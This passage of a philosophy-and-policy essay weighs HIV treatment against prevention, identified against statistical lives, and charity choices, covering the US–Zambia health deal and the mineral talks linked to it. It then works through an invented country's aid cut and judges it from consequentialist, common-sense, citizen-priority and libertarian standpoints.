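Sandefur also thinks economists were wrong to treat the budget as fixed, because PEPFAR raised new money that Congress would probably not have spent on bed nets instead. Some of his colleagues reply, in the Center for Global Development's *Did Economists Really Get Africa's AIDS Epidemic "Analytically Wrong"?*, that only $10 billion of the $15 billion was new, and that nobody knows whether a similar push for malaria or vaccines would have failed. In their view, the government made a badly informed decision and got lucky. Both sides are partly right, since a minister who can move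 money freely between treatment and prevention needs Marseille's kind of comparison, but a campaigner who can raise money only for treatment does not.

Drug prices then fell further than anyone had allowed for.

| Year | Drugs for one patient for a year |
|---|---|
| About 1993 | $100,000 |
| 1997 | $20,000 |
| 2003 | $300 |
| 2006 | $150 |
| 2024 | $37 |

The first four figures are Sandefur's, and the last, from MSF (2024), is the lowest price of the standard adult combination. If we count only the drugs, as Marseille did, his ratio of 28 to 1 has fallen to 3 to 1. With tests and clinic staff included, a year of treatment costs about 335 dollars, nearly what Marseille allowed for the drugs alone. If clinics cost about as much in 2002 as they do now, the full cost of treatment has halved, while the cost of the drugs has fallen by nine-tenths.

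The economists' factual error doesn't show that their rule was wrong. Someone in 2002 who wanted only to save the most lives might well have paid for treatment if they had known what we know now. The charities would presumably have wanted to treat the patients even if prevention had really been 28 times better value, and that view needs a separate defence.

### Identified and statistical lives

An identified life belongs to a person we can point to, such as the child in the pond or a patient at a clinic. A statistical life is one that a policy will save, though no one can say whose it is. If a condom campaign prevents fifty deaths in a city of a million, nobody will ever know which fifty people it saved.

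Psychologists have long reported that people care more about identified victims. In an experiment published in 2007 by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than twice as much as people who read statistics about hunger in Africa. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the comparison online with about a thousand people and found practically no difference. They also reanalysed earlier studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect may still exist in some settings, because the 2023 participants only said what they would give, while those in the 2007 experiment gave real money. But there is now weaker evidence for the urge to save people we can identify, which Rulli and Millum treat as a fact of psychology.

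Suppose one drug will save a patient who is otherwise certain to die. For the same money, another drug would protect 1,000 people who each have a 1 percent chance of dying. The second drug would save about ten lives and the first only one. But if we compare people's objections one at a time, as Scanlon does, the patient's is stronger, because she faces certain death and each of the others faces only a 1 percent chance of it. This is a reason to treat her first, even if the donor doesn't know her name.

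But ten of the thousand people at risk will die, and each will lose exactly what the patient would have lost. Their claims don't seem weaker just because nobody could identify them in advance, particularly when a government makes the same choice every year and so leaves ten people to die for each one it saves. There are better reasons to treat the sick first. Some prevention can wait a year, which a dying patient can't, and a drug that has been shown to work is a safer choice than a prevention programme that may fail, as most of the infection trials did. Consequentialists can accept both reasons, so neither justifies letting more people die overall.

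### The same choice now

Some drugs that prevent HIV are now about as dependable as HIV treatment. UN News (2026) describes medicines such as lenacapavir, an injection given every six months, as nearly 100 percent effective at preventing infection. i-Base's *CHAI reports impact of cuts in HIV, CD4 and viral load testing* reports that generic versions should be available from early 2027 at 40 dollars per person per year.

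If one in 100 recipients would otherwise have caught HIV that year, the drug costs 4,000 dollars for each infection it prevents. Treating one person for 30 years costs about 10,000 dollars at today's rate. So at that level of risk, the injection would probably be cheaper than treating the infections it prevents, though the cost of giving it would use up part of the saving. If only one in 1,000 would have caught HIV, the drug would cost 40,000 dollars per infection prevented, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

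UNAIDS (2026) found that when aid fell in 2025, countries stepped in to sustain treatment but often did not prioritize prevention. The number of people starting HIV prevention pills fell by 42 percent. In Zambia, a PEPFAR programme that had paid to circumcise more than 100,000 men a year ended. Circumcision is one of the few prevention methods that has worked consistently in trials. The planned supply of generic lenacapavir would cover 3 million people, but an estimated 20 million need it.

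Some bioethicists would defend these priorities. Macklin and Cowan's *Given Financial Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs* opposes moving the drugs from treatment to prevention. Patients already on treatment also have an added claim to it because they have come to rely on it. The Center for Global Development has described a proposal by Bongaarts and Over to keep commitments to those patients and otherwise favour whatever does the most good. This is a sensible compromise while a budget is growing. But patients need the drugs for life, and every year of poor prevention adds more patients, so in a shrinking budget the commitments can use up all the money that might have prevented new infections.

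### One child or two

A case by the philosopher Joe Horton suggests that people who have already done their share are still not free to give extra money to whatever cause they like. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can walk away, hold open a small gap that lets one child escape, or hold open a larger gap that lets both escape. Holding open either gap will crush your arms.

Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* sets out a puzzle that Horton calls the all or nothing problem. Suppose you can save either one child or two, and both options require the same great sacrifice from you. It seems that you may save neither, because the sacrifice is so great. It also seems wrong to save only one, since you could save the other as well without sacrificing anything more. But if we should always do something permissible rather than something wrong, you ought to let both children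 die rather than save one, which is absurd.

Horton argues that a person willing to lose her arms for one child cannot use that cost as an excuse, so she ought to save both. If she won't save both, she ought at least to save one. Theron Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, objects that this seems to ask less of mean people than of generous ones. He proposes instead that if you are not going to save both children, you may save only one. Muñoz rejects the assumption that a wrong act must be a worse choice than a permissible one. On his view, the cost gives you a right to refuse the sacrifice, but not a right to make it and save only one child.

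In a commonly cited example, $40,000 can train a guide dog for one blind American or pay for operations that reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, for 2,000 people in Africa. You may be free to keep the money, but Pummer argues in *Whether and Where to Give* that it is often wrong to give it to a cause that does much less good than another you could support at no greater cost to yourself.

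He allows for personal attachments, so a donor who cares especially about blindness may choose a charity for the blind that does slightly less good than another. But avoiding a small extra sacrifice does not justify saving far fewer people. If you could save one person by losing an arm, or a hundred by losing an arm and getting a mild sore throat, he thinks it would be wrong to save the one.

Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, calls this "half-hearted non-consequentialism", because it assumes that we must do what is best unless the sacrifice excuses us. Without that assumption, doing less would need no excuse. *Something Is Okay!*, a paper in Philosophy & Public Affairs, defends doing something to help others without doing everything. Horton and Pummer, in *Suboptimal charity*, reply that they can revise their arguments so that non-consequentialists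 can accept them. Pummer's conclusion is most convincing when the difference in benefit is enormous and the two groups need similar help, as with the guide dog and the eye operations, and much less convincing when one good health programme is a third better than another.

### When the state has already taxed

According to Pummer, a person may refuse to give because of what giving would cost her. Once a government has collected a tax for aid, taxpayers have already paid that cost. Pummer describes a similar case by Shelly Kagan. You may refuse to run into a burning building, but once you are inside and can carry out either a child or a parrot, you can't choose the parrot. A minister with an aid budget is in the position of the person inside, whereas a private donor can still refuse to give.

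Ministers can't use their personal attachment to a cause to justify funding it, since the money isn't theirs. So a state seems to have less freedom than a private donor to choose a much less effective programme.

Governments still have some freedom to choose, however. Legislatures vote for aid for several purposes, so a port funded to help an ally shouldn't be judged as a failed attempt to save lives. Pummer's principle also applies only when everything else is equal, which it isn't if the government has made promises to patients or if the evidence for one programme is much weaker. He accepts that there may be no single best cause, only a group of good ones that we can't rank. A minister needn't move money from tuberculosis to malaria whenever the estimated cost of preventing a death changes by a few hundred dollars.

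Critics of Pummer worry that donors who give badly will stop giving, since on his view that would also avoid doing wrong. He suggests that it may also be wrong to stop for that reason alone when the donor could have done better at no extra cost. The same reply applies to politicians who want to abolish aid because officials waste some of it. Waste is a reason to move the money to a better programme, and it justifies ending aid only if no better programme exists. If the government can prevent large harms at small cost, it was already obliged to help.

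### Aid in exchange for something

A donor may also choose whom to help based on what it will get in return. Collier expects aid for mutual benefit to lead to larger budgets, but he concedes that these may or may not make up for the money it diverts to less useful projects. Suppose a donor would otherwise give 100 million dollars to a programme that saves a life for every 5,000 dollars, which would save 20,000 people. If the prospect of a return led it to give 200 million dollars to a programme half as effective, it would save the same number.

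One of Collier's examples is China's deals in Africa since 2000. A Chinese company builds infrastructure that an African government wants, using a cheap Chinese loan, and in return a Chinese company gets the right to extract natural resources. African governments liked choosing the projects and escaping Western conditions. But the terms were usually secret and no other country could bid, so nobody knew whether the price was fair. Collier thinks the lack of competition was the main fault.

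The stakes were much higher for American health aid to Zambia, where PEPFAR paid for 84 percent of the HIV programme in 2024 and 1.3 million people take HIV drugs. Cullinan (2026) reports in *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* that the United States announced a plan in December 2025 to offer a large grant in exchange for cooperation on mining and business reforms. In March 2026, The New York Times quoted a leaked State Department memo saying that success required "willingness to publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". PEPFAR's chief science officer, Mike Reid, resigned in protest. The newspaper had also seen a draft that tied HIV funding to access to minerals, according to Davis Vanguard's *Zambia’s HIV Services Collapse as US Cuts PEPFAR Funding*, and the State Department had warned that all support would end without a deal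 by 30 April.

The United States and Zambia finally signed a health agreement on 8 October. The United States intends to provide 1.52 billion dollars over five years, and Zambia has promised to raise its own health spending by 975 million. The Zambian government says the deal contains no minerals clause (Zimba 2026, *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*). The health minister, Roma Chilengi, denied there had ever been one and said the dispute was about patient data and biological specimens. The American ambassador had also denied a link in May (Al Mouahidi 2026, *Zambia secures $1.5bn US health funding after revising data-sharing terms*). But Zambia's foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, said at the signing that his government had insisted on "decoupling" a health agreement from one on minerals, which the two countries are still negotiating. His account fits the American announcement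 of December 2025 and the reported draft, so the United States probably did try to link the two, though the signed agreement doesn't.

Suppose the passer-by at the pond offers to save the child only if her father first signs over his farm. The father will agree, and he and his daughter will be better off than if the man had walked on, but the offer is still outrageous. In a similar puzzle from Horton, which Muñoz discusses, Bob needs $1,000 for treatment that will save his sight, and you will pay only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day. If you may keep your money, why is it wrong to make an offer that Bob prefers to getting no help? Muñoz answers that you have a right not to get involved, but no right to help on exploitative terms. He admits that this doesn't explain what makes exploitation wrong.

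The pond case has a simpler answer. The passer-by has no right to walk on, so he is trying to sell help that he already owes. The same is true of HIV drugs if the duty of easy rescue covers them. The American share of the Zambian agreement is about 300 million dollars a year, or 90 cents per American. If a government may not withhold life-saving drugs at that price, it may not threaten to withhold them to get access to copper either. It can bargain over roads and power stations, which the duty of rescue usually doesn't require it to fund.

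Other conditions are easier to defend. The passer-by may ask the father to hold a rope. Similarly, a donor may ask a government to spend more on health or to stop officials stealing medicines, since both help patients. A donor may also welcome benefits to itself that do not burden the recipient. The senior American diplomat in Lusaka said, correctly, that detecting outbreaks in Zambia would protect Americans too, and nobody has reason to object to that.

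American officials could reply that Congress might not fund health aid unless the United States gets something in return. Consequentialists have to take this seriously, because patients are better off with drugs on bad terms than with none. But a threat to withdraw the drugs is credible only if the donor is prepared to carry it out, which means patients would die if the mining negotiations failed. The United States could instead offer Zambia a fair price for its minerals, so the threat is useful only for getting better terms than Zambia would otherwise accept.

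Choosing recipients by what they can offer also changes who gets help. Zambia is one of the world's largest copper producers and has lithium and cobalt as well. A country without minerals would have nothing to trade, even if it had just as many patients and they were just as sick.

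## One aid cut judged step by step

This section uses an invented country with 50 million people and a national income of 2.5 trillion dollars, 0.5 percent of which it spends on aid. Its government lowers that share to 0.3 percent, starting at once, and says it will spend the savings on public services at home. Britain is also cutting its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income, so British figures provide a check on several of the invented ones.

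### The calculation

1. Aid falls from 12.5 to 7.5 billion dollars a year. The cut saves 5 billion dollars, or 100 dollars per resident.
2. One billion dollars of the cut falls on health programmes that prevent a death for every 5,000 to 25,000 dollars. Without that money, 40,000 to 200,000 more people would die each year.
3. Aid does some harm, and other donors and local governments will replace part of what the country withdraws. Halving the number of deaths to allow for both leaves 20,000 to 100,000.
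4. At home, the same billion saves a life for every 2.5 million dollars, or 400 lives.
5. To prefer the home use, the government must count a citizen's life as worth at least 50 foreign lives (20,000 ÷ 400). If the aid was at its most effective, the weight rises to 250 (100,000 ÷ 400).

The weight of 100 that Scott Alexander calculated for PEPFAR falls inside this range.

### Testing the inputs

One billion dollars is a fifth of the cut. According to Bond (2025), a network of British aid charities, Britain's health aid fell by £447.5 million, or 46 percent, in 2025–26. That is about 7 percent of the roughly £6 billion a year that Britain will eventually withdraw. Health received 26 percent of USAID's payments in fiscal 2024, so a cut spread evenly there would have fallen more heavily on health. If the invented country followed Britain, it would take 350 million dollars from health, and 7,000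 to 35,000 people would die each year. The weight would stay the same, because the smaller sum would also save fewer lives at home.

The assumed cost of preventing a death abroad is cautious. The Center for Global Development puts the average cost for American health aid at 3,457 dollars. *Our Top Charities* (2025), from the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives 3,500 to 5,500 dollars for its four recommended programmes. The upper figure of 25,000 dollars is close to Alexander's estimate for PEPFAR.

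Halving the deaths is the weakest step. For some programmes the Center for Global Development has made two estimates, one that assumes nobody replaces the American money and one that compares countries with and without the programme. The cost per death prevented by childhood vaccines is 2,059 dollars by the first method and 53,409 by the second, so halving the deaths is far too small a correction there. For HIV the cost falls from 3,883 to 2,188 dollars, perhaps because the comparison between countries overstates what PEPFAR achieved.

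Experience since 2025 is just as mixed. Most South African patients apparently stayed on treatment, but Nigeria's legislature replaced only about two-fifths of the health aid the country may have lost. Help from other rich countries is unlikely. CIDRAP reports projections that between 2023 and 2026 aid will fall by 56 percent in the United States, 39 percent in Britain, 36 percent in Germany and 18.5 percent in France. Halving is no more than a reasonable guess for a mixture of countries.

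The answer depends most on the cost of saving a life at home. American estimates are near the 2.5 million dollars assumed in this example. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *New Simulation Finds Max Cost for Cost-effective Health Treatments* describes a simulation in which every extra 10 million dollars of health spending left 1,860 people uninsured and led to five deaths, or one for every 2 million dollars. NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* puts the cost of saving a life by expanding Medicaid at about 5.4 million dollars.

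The English estimate is far lower. Cross, Claxton and Hill calculate in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that every £153,000 (about $204,000) of extra spending on existing National Health Service (NHS) services prevents one death. The gap may be partly because the NHS treats people who are already ill, while an insurance scheme also covers many healthy people.

The government could also return the money to taxpayers. People with higher incomes tend to live longer, and *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* estimates one extra death for roughly every $108.5 million that people lose. By that estimate, a refund of $1 billion would save about nine lives.

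| Use of 1 billion dollars at home | Lives saved | Weight needed to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing NHS services | 4,900 | 4–20 |
| Avoiding a rise in American health costs | 500 | 40–200 |
| The invented programme | 400 | 50–250 |
| Expanding Medicaid | 185 | 110–540 |
| A tax refund | 9 | 2,200–10,900 |

*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a reply to Cross and colleagues, objects that the NHS figure comes from a statistical model, not from observed deaths. The reply also mentions estimates by the same research group as low as £6,000 for a year of healthy life, whereas the British health department uses £15,000. At the lowest estimate, the NHS would save about 2.5 times as many lives, and the weight needed could fall below 2.

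However, counting deaths leaves out how many years each person gains. At £15,000 per healthy year, £153,000 buys about ten such years, including gains for patients who would have survived anyway. The University of Chicago puts the cost of Medicaid at $179,000 per year of life, which works out at 30 years per life saved. Abroad, a child saved from malaria gains far more years than an HIV patient does from one year's drugs. If each death prevented abroad gained 30 healthy years on average, the weight needed to prefer the NHS would rise from 4–20 to 12–60.

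The invented weight of 50 to 250 is therefore reasonable for an ordinary programme at home but much too high for a good public health service, so anyone defending the cut should say exactly where the money will go.

The billion dollars for health has to be compared with what that billion could do at home, not with what the whole 5 billion could do. At the English rate, 5 billion dollars would save about 24,500 lives at home, more than the 20,000 deaths at the low end of the range abroad. If the other 4 billion of aid prevented no deaths, a minister could claim that the whole cut saved lives overall. But he could have cut only that 4 billion, which would save 19,600 people at home without ending anyone's treatment abroad.

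### Four verdicts

The common-sense moralist accepts the duty of easy rescue and thinks it applies here because people will die. The state inherits the duty from citizens who could each spare a little, the programmes prevent deaths, and keeping them costs 20 dollars per resident a year. He concludes that the government acts wrongly when it stops them, and he can say so without deciding how much more weight it may give its own residents. Stopping them suddenly also wrongs the patients who relied on the drugs. He may let the government cut the other 4 billion dollars, provided that it keeps its promises and does not withdraw emergency relief.

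The British government also knew the risk. Bond's *Gender, education and health programmes cut in FCDO’s UK aid allocations* (2025) quotes the government's own assessment that reductions in health spending "risk an increase in disease burden and ultimately in deaths".

The moralist might change his mind if the 20 dollars could come only from a hospital that would then have to turn away dying patients, but a rich country can nearly always find the money elsewhere.

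The consequentialist also condemns the cut, but she judges it by its total results rather than by whether the sacrifice is small. She finds that it causes more deaths than it prevents, even if the money goes to the NHS. Her verdict would change only if other donors and local governments prevented 88 to 98 percent of the deaths in step 2, rather than half. She disagrees with the moralist about how much the country should sacrifice, because she would have it keep giving long after giving became painful, and she thinks even the old 0.5 percent was too little.

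Someone who believes in strong priority for citizens agrees that a government may owe foreigners something, but gives foreign lives less weight. Suppose she counts one citizen's life as worth 20 foreign lives. She may then approve of the cut if the money goes to health care as good as the English estimate suggests, but she has to oppose it if the money goes to the invented programme or to tax refunds. Someone who puts every need at home before any need abroad can approve of the cut without these calculations.

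The libertarian disagrees with the others at a much earlier step, over whether the state may tax people to help strangers. He thinks it may not, so he welcomes the cut, and evidence about deaths cannot change his mind. But he objects to the government's plan to spend the money on public services, since that also takes from some people to help others. He wants the government to return 100 dollars to each resident and to honour the contracts it has already signed.

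He can still regard helping as a virtue. If one resident in ten gave the 20 dollars that had paid for health programmes to a charity that prevents one death per 5,500 dollars, the highest of GiveWell's four figures, their donations would prevent about 18,000 deaths a year. Anyone who objects only to compulsion could at least recommend such donations.

### If the government cuts gradually

Suppose the government withdraws the billion dollars in four equal yearly steps. Over the first three years it spends 1.5 billion dollars more than if it had stopped at once, a total of 30 dollars per resident. On the halved figures, that spending prevents 30,000 to 150,000 deaths. The gradual withdrawal also gives health ministries and other donors time to plan.

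If as a result they eventually prevented three-quarters of the deaths instead of half, the cut would cause 10,000 to 50,000 deaths a year. The weight needed to justify it would fall to 25–125 for the invented programme and to 2–10 for the NHS. The moralist would no longer object to the lack of warning, but he would keep his main objection, because people would still be dying for lack of 20 dollars per resident.

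The timing of the cuts matters too. Baroness Chapman, Britain's development minister, wrote in *Publication of FCDO’s Multi‑Year ODA Allocations (2026/27–2028/29)* (2026) that the new aid allocations gave "three years of predictable budgets". She wrote this less than two weeks before the first of those financial years began. allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026) reports that British aid to Malawi will fall from £50.2 million to £20 million in the first year, then to £10 million in the second and £5 million in the third. Two-thirds of the reduction comes in the first year, for which Malawi had the least time to prepare.

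Malawi will struggle to find a replacement, too. It is one of the poorest countries in the world, and its American aid, which the Center for Global Development estimated had been saving about 91,000 lives a year, was also at risk.

### If the government cuts only low-impact projects

The government could instead spare its health programmes and take the billion from projects that prevent one death for every 500,000 dollars. That implies 2,000 deaths, or about 1,000 after halving. If the money goes to the invented programme, a citizen's life must count 2.5 times as much as a foreigner's to justify the cut. At the English rate, the cut prevents more deaths than it causes, so it is justified even if foreigners count equally. The moralist and the believer in priority for citizens can both accept this cut.

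The consequentialist agrees that the projects should end, but she still objects to the cut because she would move the money to better aid. Even if bed nets cost 11,000 dollars per death prevented, twice GiveWell's figure, a billion dollars would prevent about 90,000 deaths.

Cameron Hill reports that Britain's Foreign Office will cut growth programmes by 75 percent and energy and climate programmes by 61 percent over three years, while its spending on health, education, governance and gender, taken together, will not fall. The UK Government's *Future of UK aid and development assistance* says the government is protecting its allocations to Gavi and to the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. But health funding had already fallen by nearly half the year before, and global spending on a theme can hold steady while a single country such as Malawi loses almost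 all its funding.

A government making a large cut also runs out of low-impact projects to cut. Suppose that health and emergency relief take half of the invented country's aid, as they did at USAID. Sparing them would mean cutting everything else by 80 percent. If housing refugees at home takes another 13 percent, the average for donors, only 4.6 billion dollars remains for other projects, less than the government wants to save. Britain spent £2.3 billion on housing refugees in 2024–25, according to Hill, about a quarter of an aid budget set at 0.3 percent of its national income.

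### If the money goes to defence

Suppose a war would kill 500,000 of the country's citizens. If the billion taken from health went to the armed forces, it would have to lower the yearly chance of that war by 4 to 20 percentage points to save as many people as the cut killed. For someone who values one citizen's life as much as the lives of 20 foreigners, a reduction of 0.2 to 1 percentage point would be enough.

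The consequentialist will probably still oppose the cut, unless war is close and the army lacks something cheap and decisive. The believer in priority for citizens has a better case than she had with the tax refund, but it relies on a number that nobody can check. The libertarian may approve of both halves of the policy this time, since many libertarians think protecting people from attack is a proper use of taxes.

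The moralist accepts that defence could justify a serious loss of aid, but asks why this particular billion must go to defence. The government could give the armed forces the other 4 billion dollars and raise the rest with a tax of 20 dollars per resident. He would have to weigh the patients against the soldiers only if the government could not do that.

| | Consequentialist | Common-sense moralist | Citizen worth 20 foreigners | Libertarian |
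|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the view departs | Denies that a small cost is the limit | Accepts every check | Weight given to foreign lives | Whether the state may tax for rescue |
| Immediate cut | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, unless the money saves lives as cheaply as the NHS | Right to cut, wrong to spend the money on public services |
| Gradual cut | Wrong, but causes fewer deaths | Wrong until others can take over | Wrong, unless the money goes to similarly good care | Right, though slower than he would like |
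| Low-impact projects only | Wrong to move the money home | Permissible if the government keeps its promises | Permissible | Right to cut |
| Health money moved to defence | Wrong, unless it greatly lowers the risk of war | Wrong if a small tax could pay for both | Depends on a risk nobody can measure | Right to cut, and perhaps to spend |

### Common mistakes

Using an average is a mistake when the programme that closes is unusual. One sign of this mistake is that the estimate would be the same whichever clinic lost its money. At 2,059 dollars per death, withdrawing a billion dollars from vaccines would kill 486,000 people. At 53,409 dollars per death, it would kill 19,000, and only this second estimate allows for governments that would buy the vaccines themselves.

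Averages can also miss the effect of a government's choices about what to cut. The Center for Global Development calculated that the health and humanitarian cuts the Trump administration proposed for 2026 put nearly a million lives at risk. That estimate would fall below a quarter of a million if officials moved all the remaining health money to tuberculosis, but the think tank did not expect them to. It also did not believe officials who said they would cut only waste, because so much of the budget already went to cheap and effective treatment. An average is more reliable when a cut removes nearly all of a programme than when it removes a tenth, because officials who close everything cannot protect the most effective parts.

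Another mistake is to assume that the saved money goes to its best use. You can suspect it when a minister talks about hospitals but no hospital's budget rises. Alexander made this point about Washington, and Britain's health service provides another example. In December 2025 the government agreed to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3 to at least 0.6 percent of GDP by 2036, an increase larger than the whole aid cut. The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, says that money spent on new branded medicines brings half the health benefit of the same money spent on existing services. An extra billion dollars spent on those medicines would save about 2,450 lives instead of 4,900, so the weight needed to justify taking it from aid would double to between 8 and 41.

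Defenders of aid make the same mistake in reverse when they compare the best health programme abroad with the worst project at home. The fair comparison is between the programme that will actually lose the money and whatever will receive it. If nobody knows what will receive it, it is better to assume a typical use than an unusually good or bad one.

People also make the mistake of inferring that a cut is not wrong because it is not killing. They usually stop arguing once they have established that malaria, not the minister, killed the child. They may be right about the killing on McMahan's test, since the invented government is withdrawing its own unfinished aid. But the passer-by who leaves the child in the pond doesn't kill her either, and he acts wrongly because he could have saved her and only muddied his clothes.
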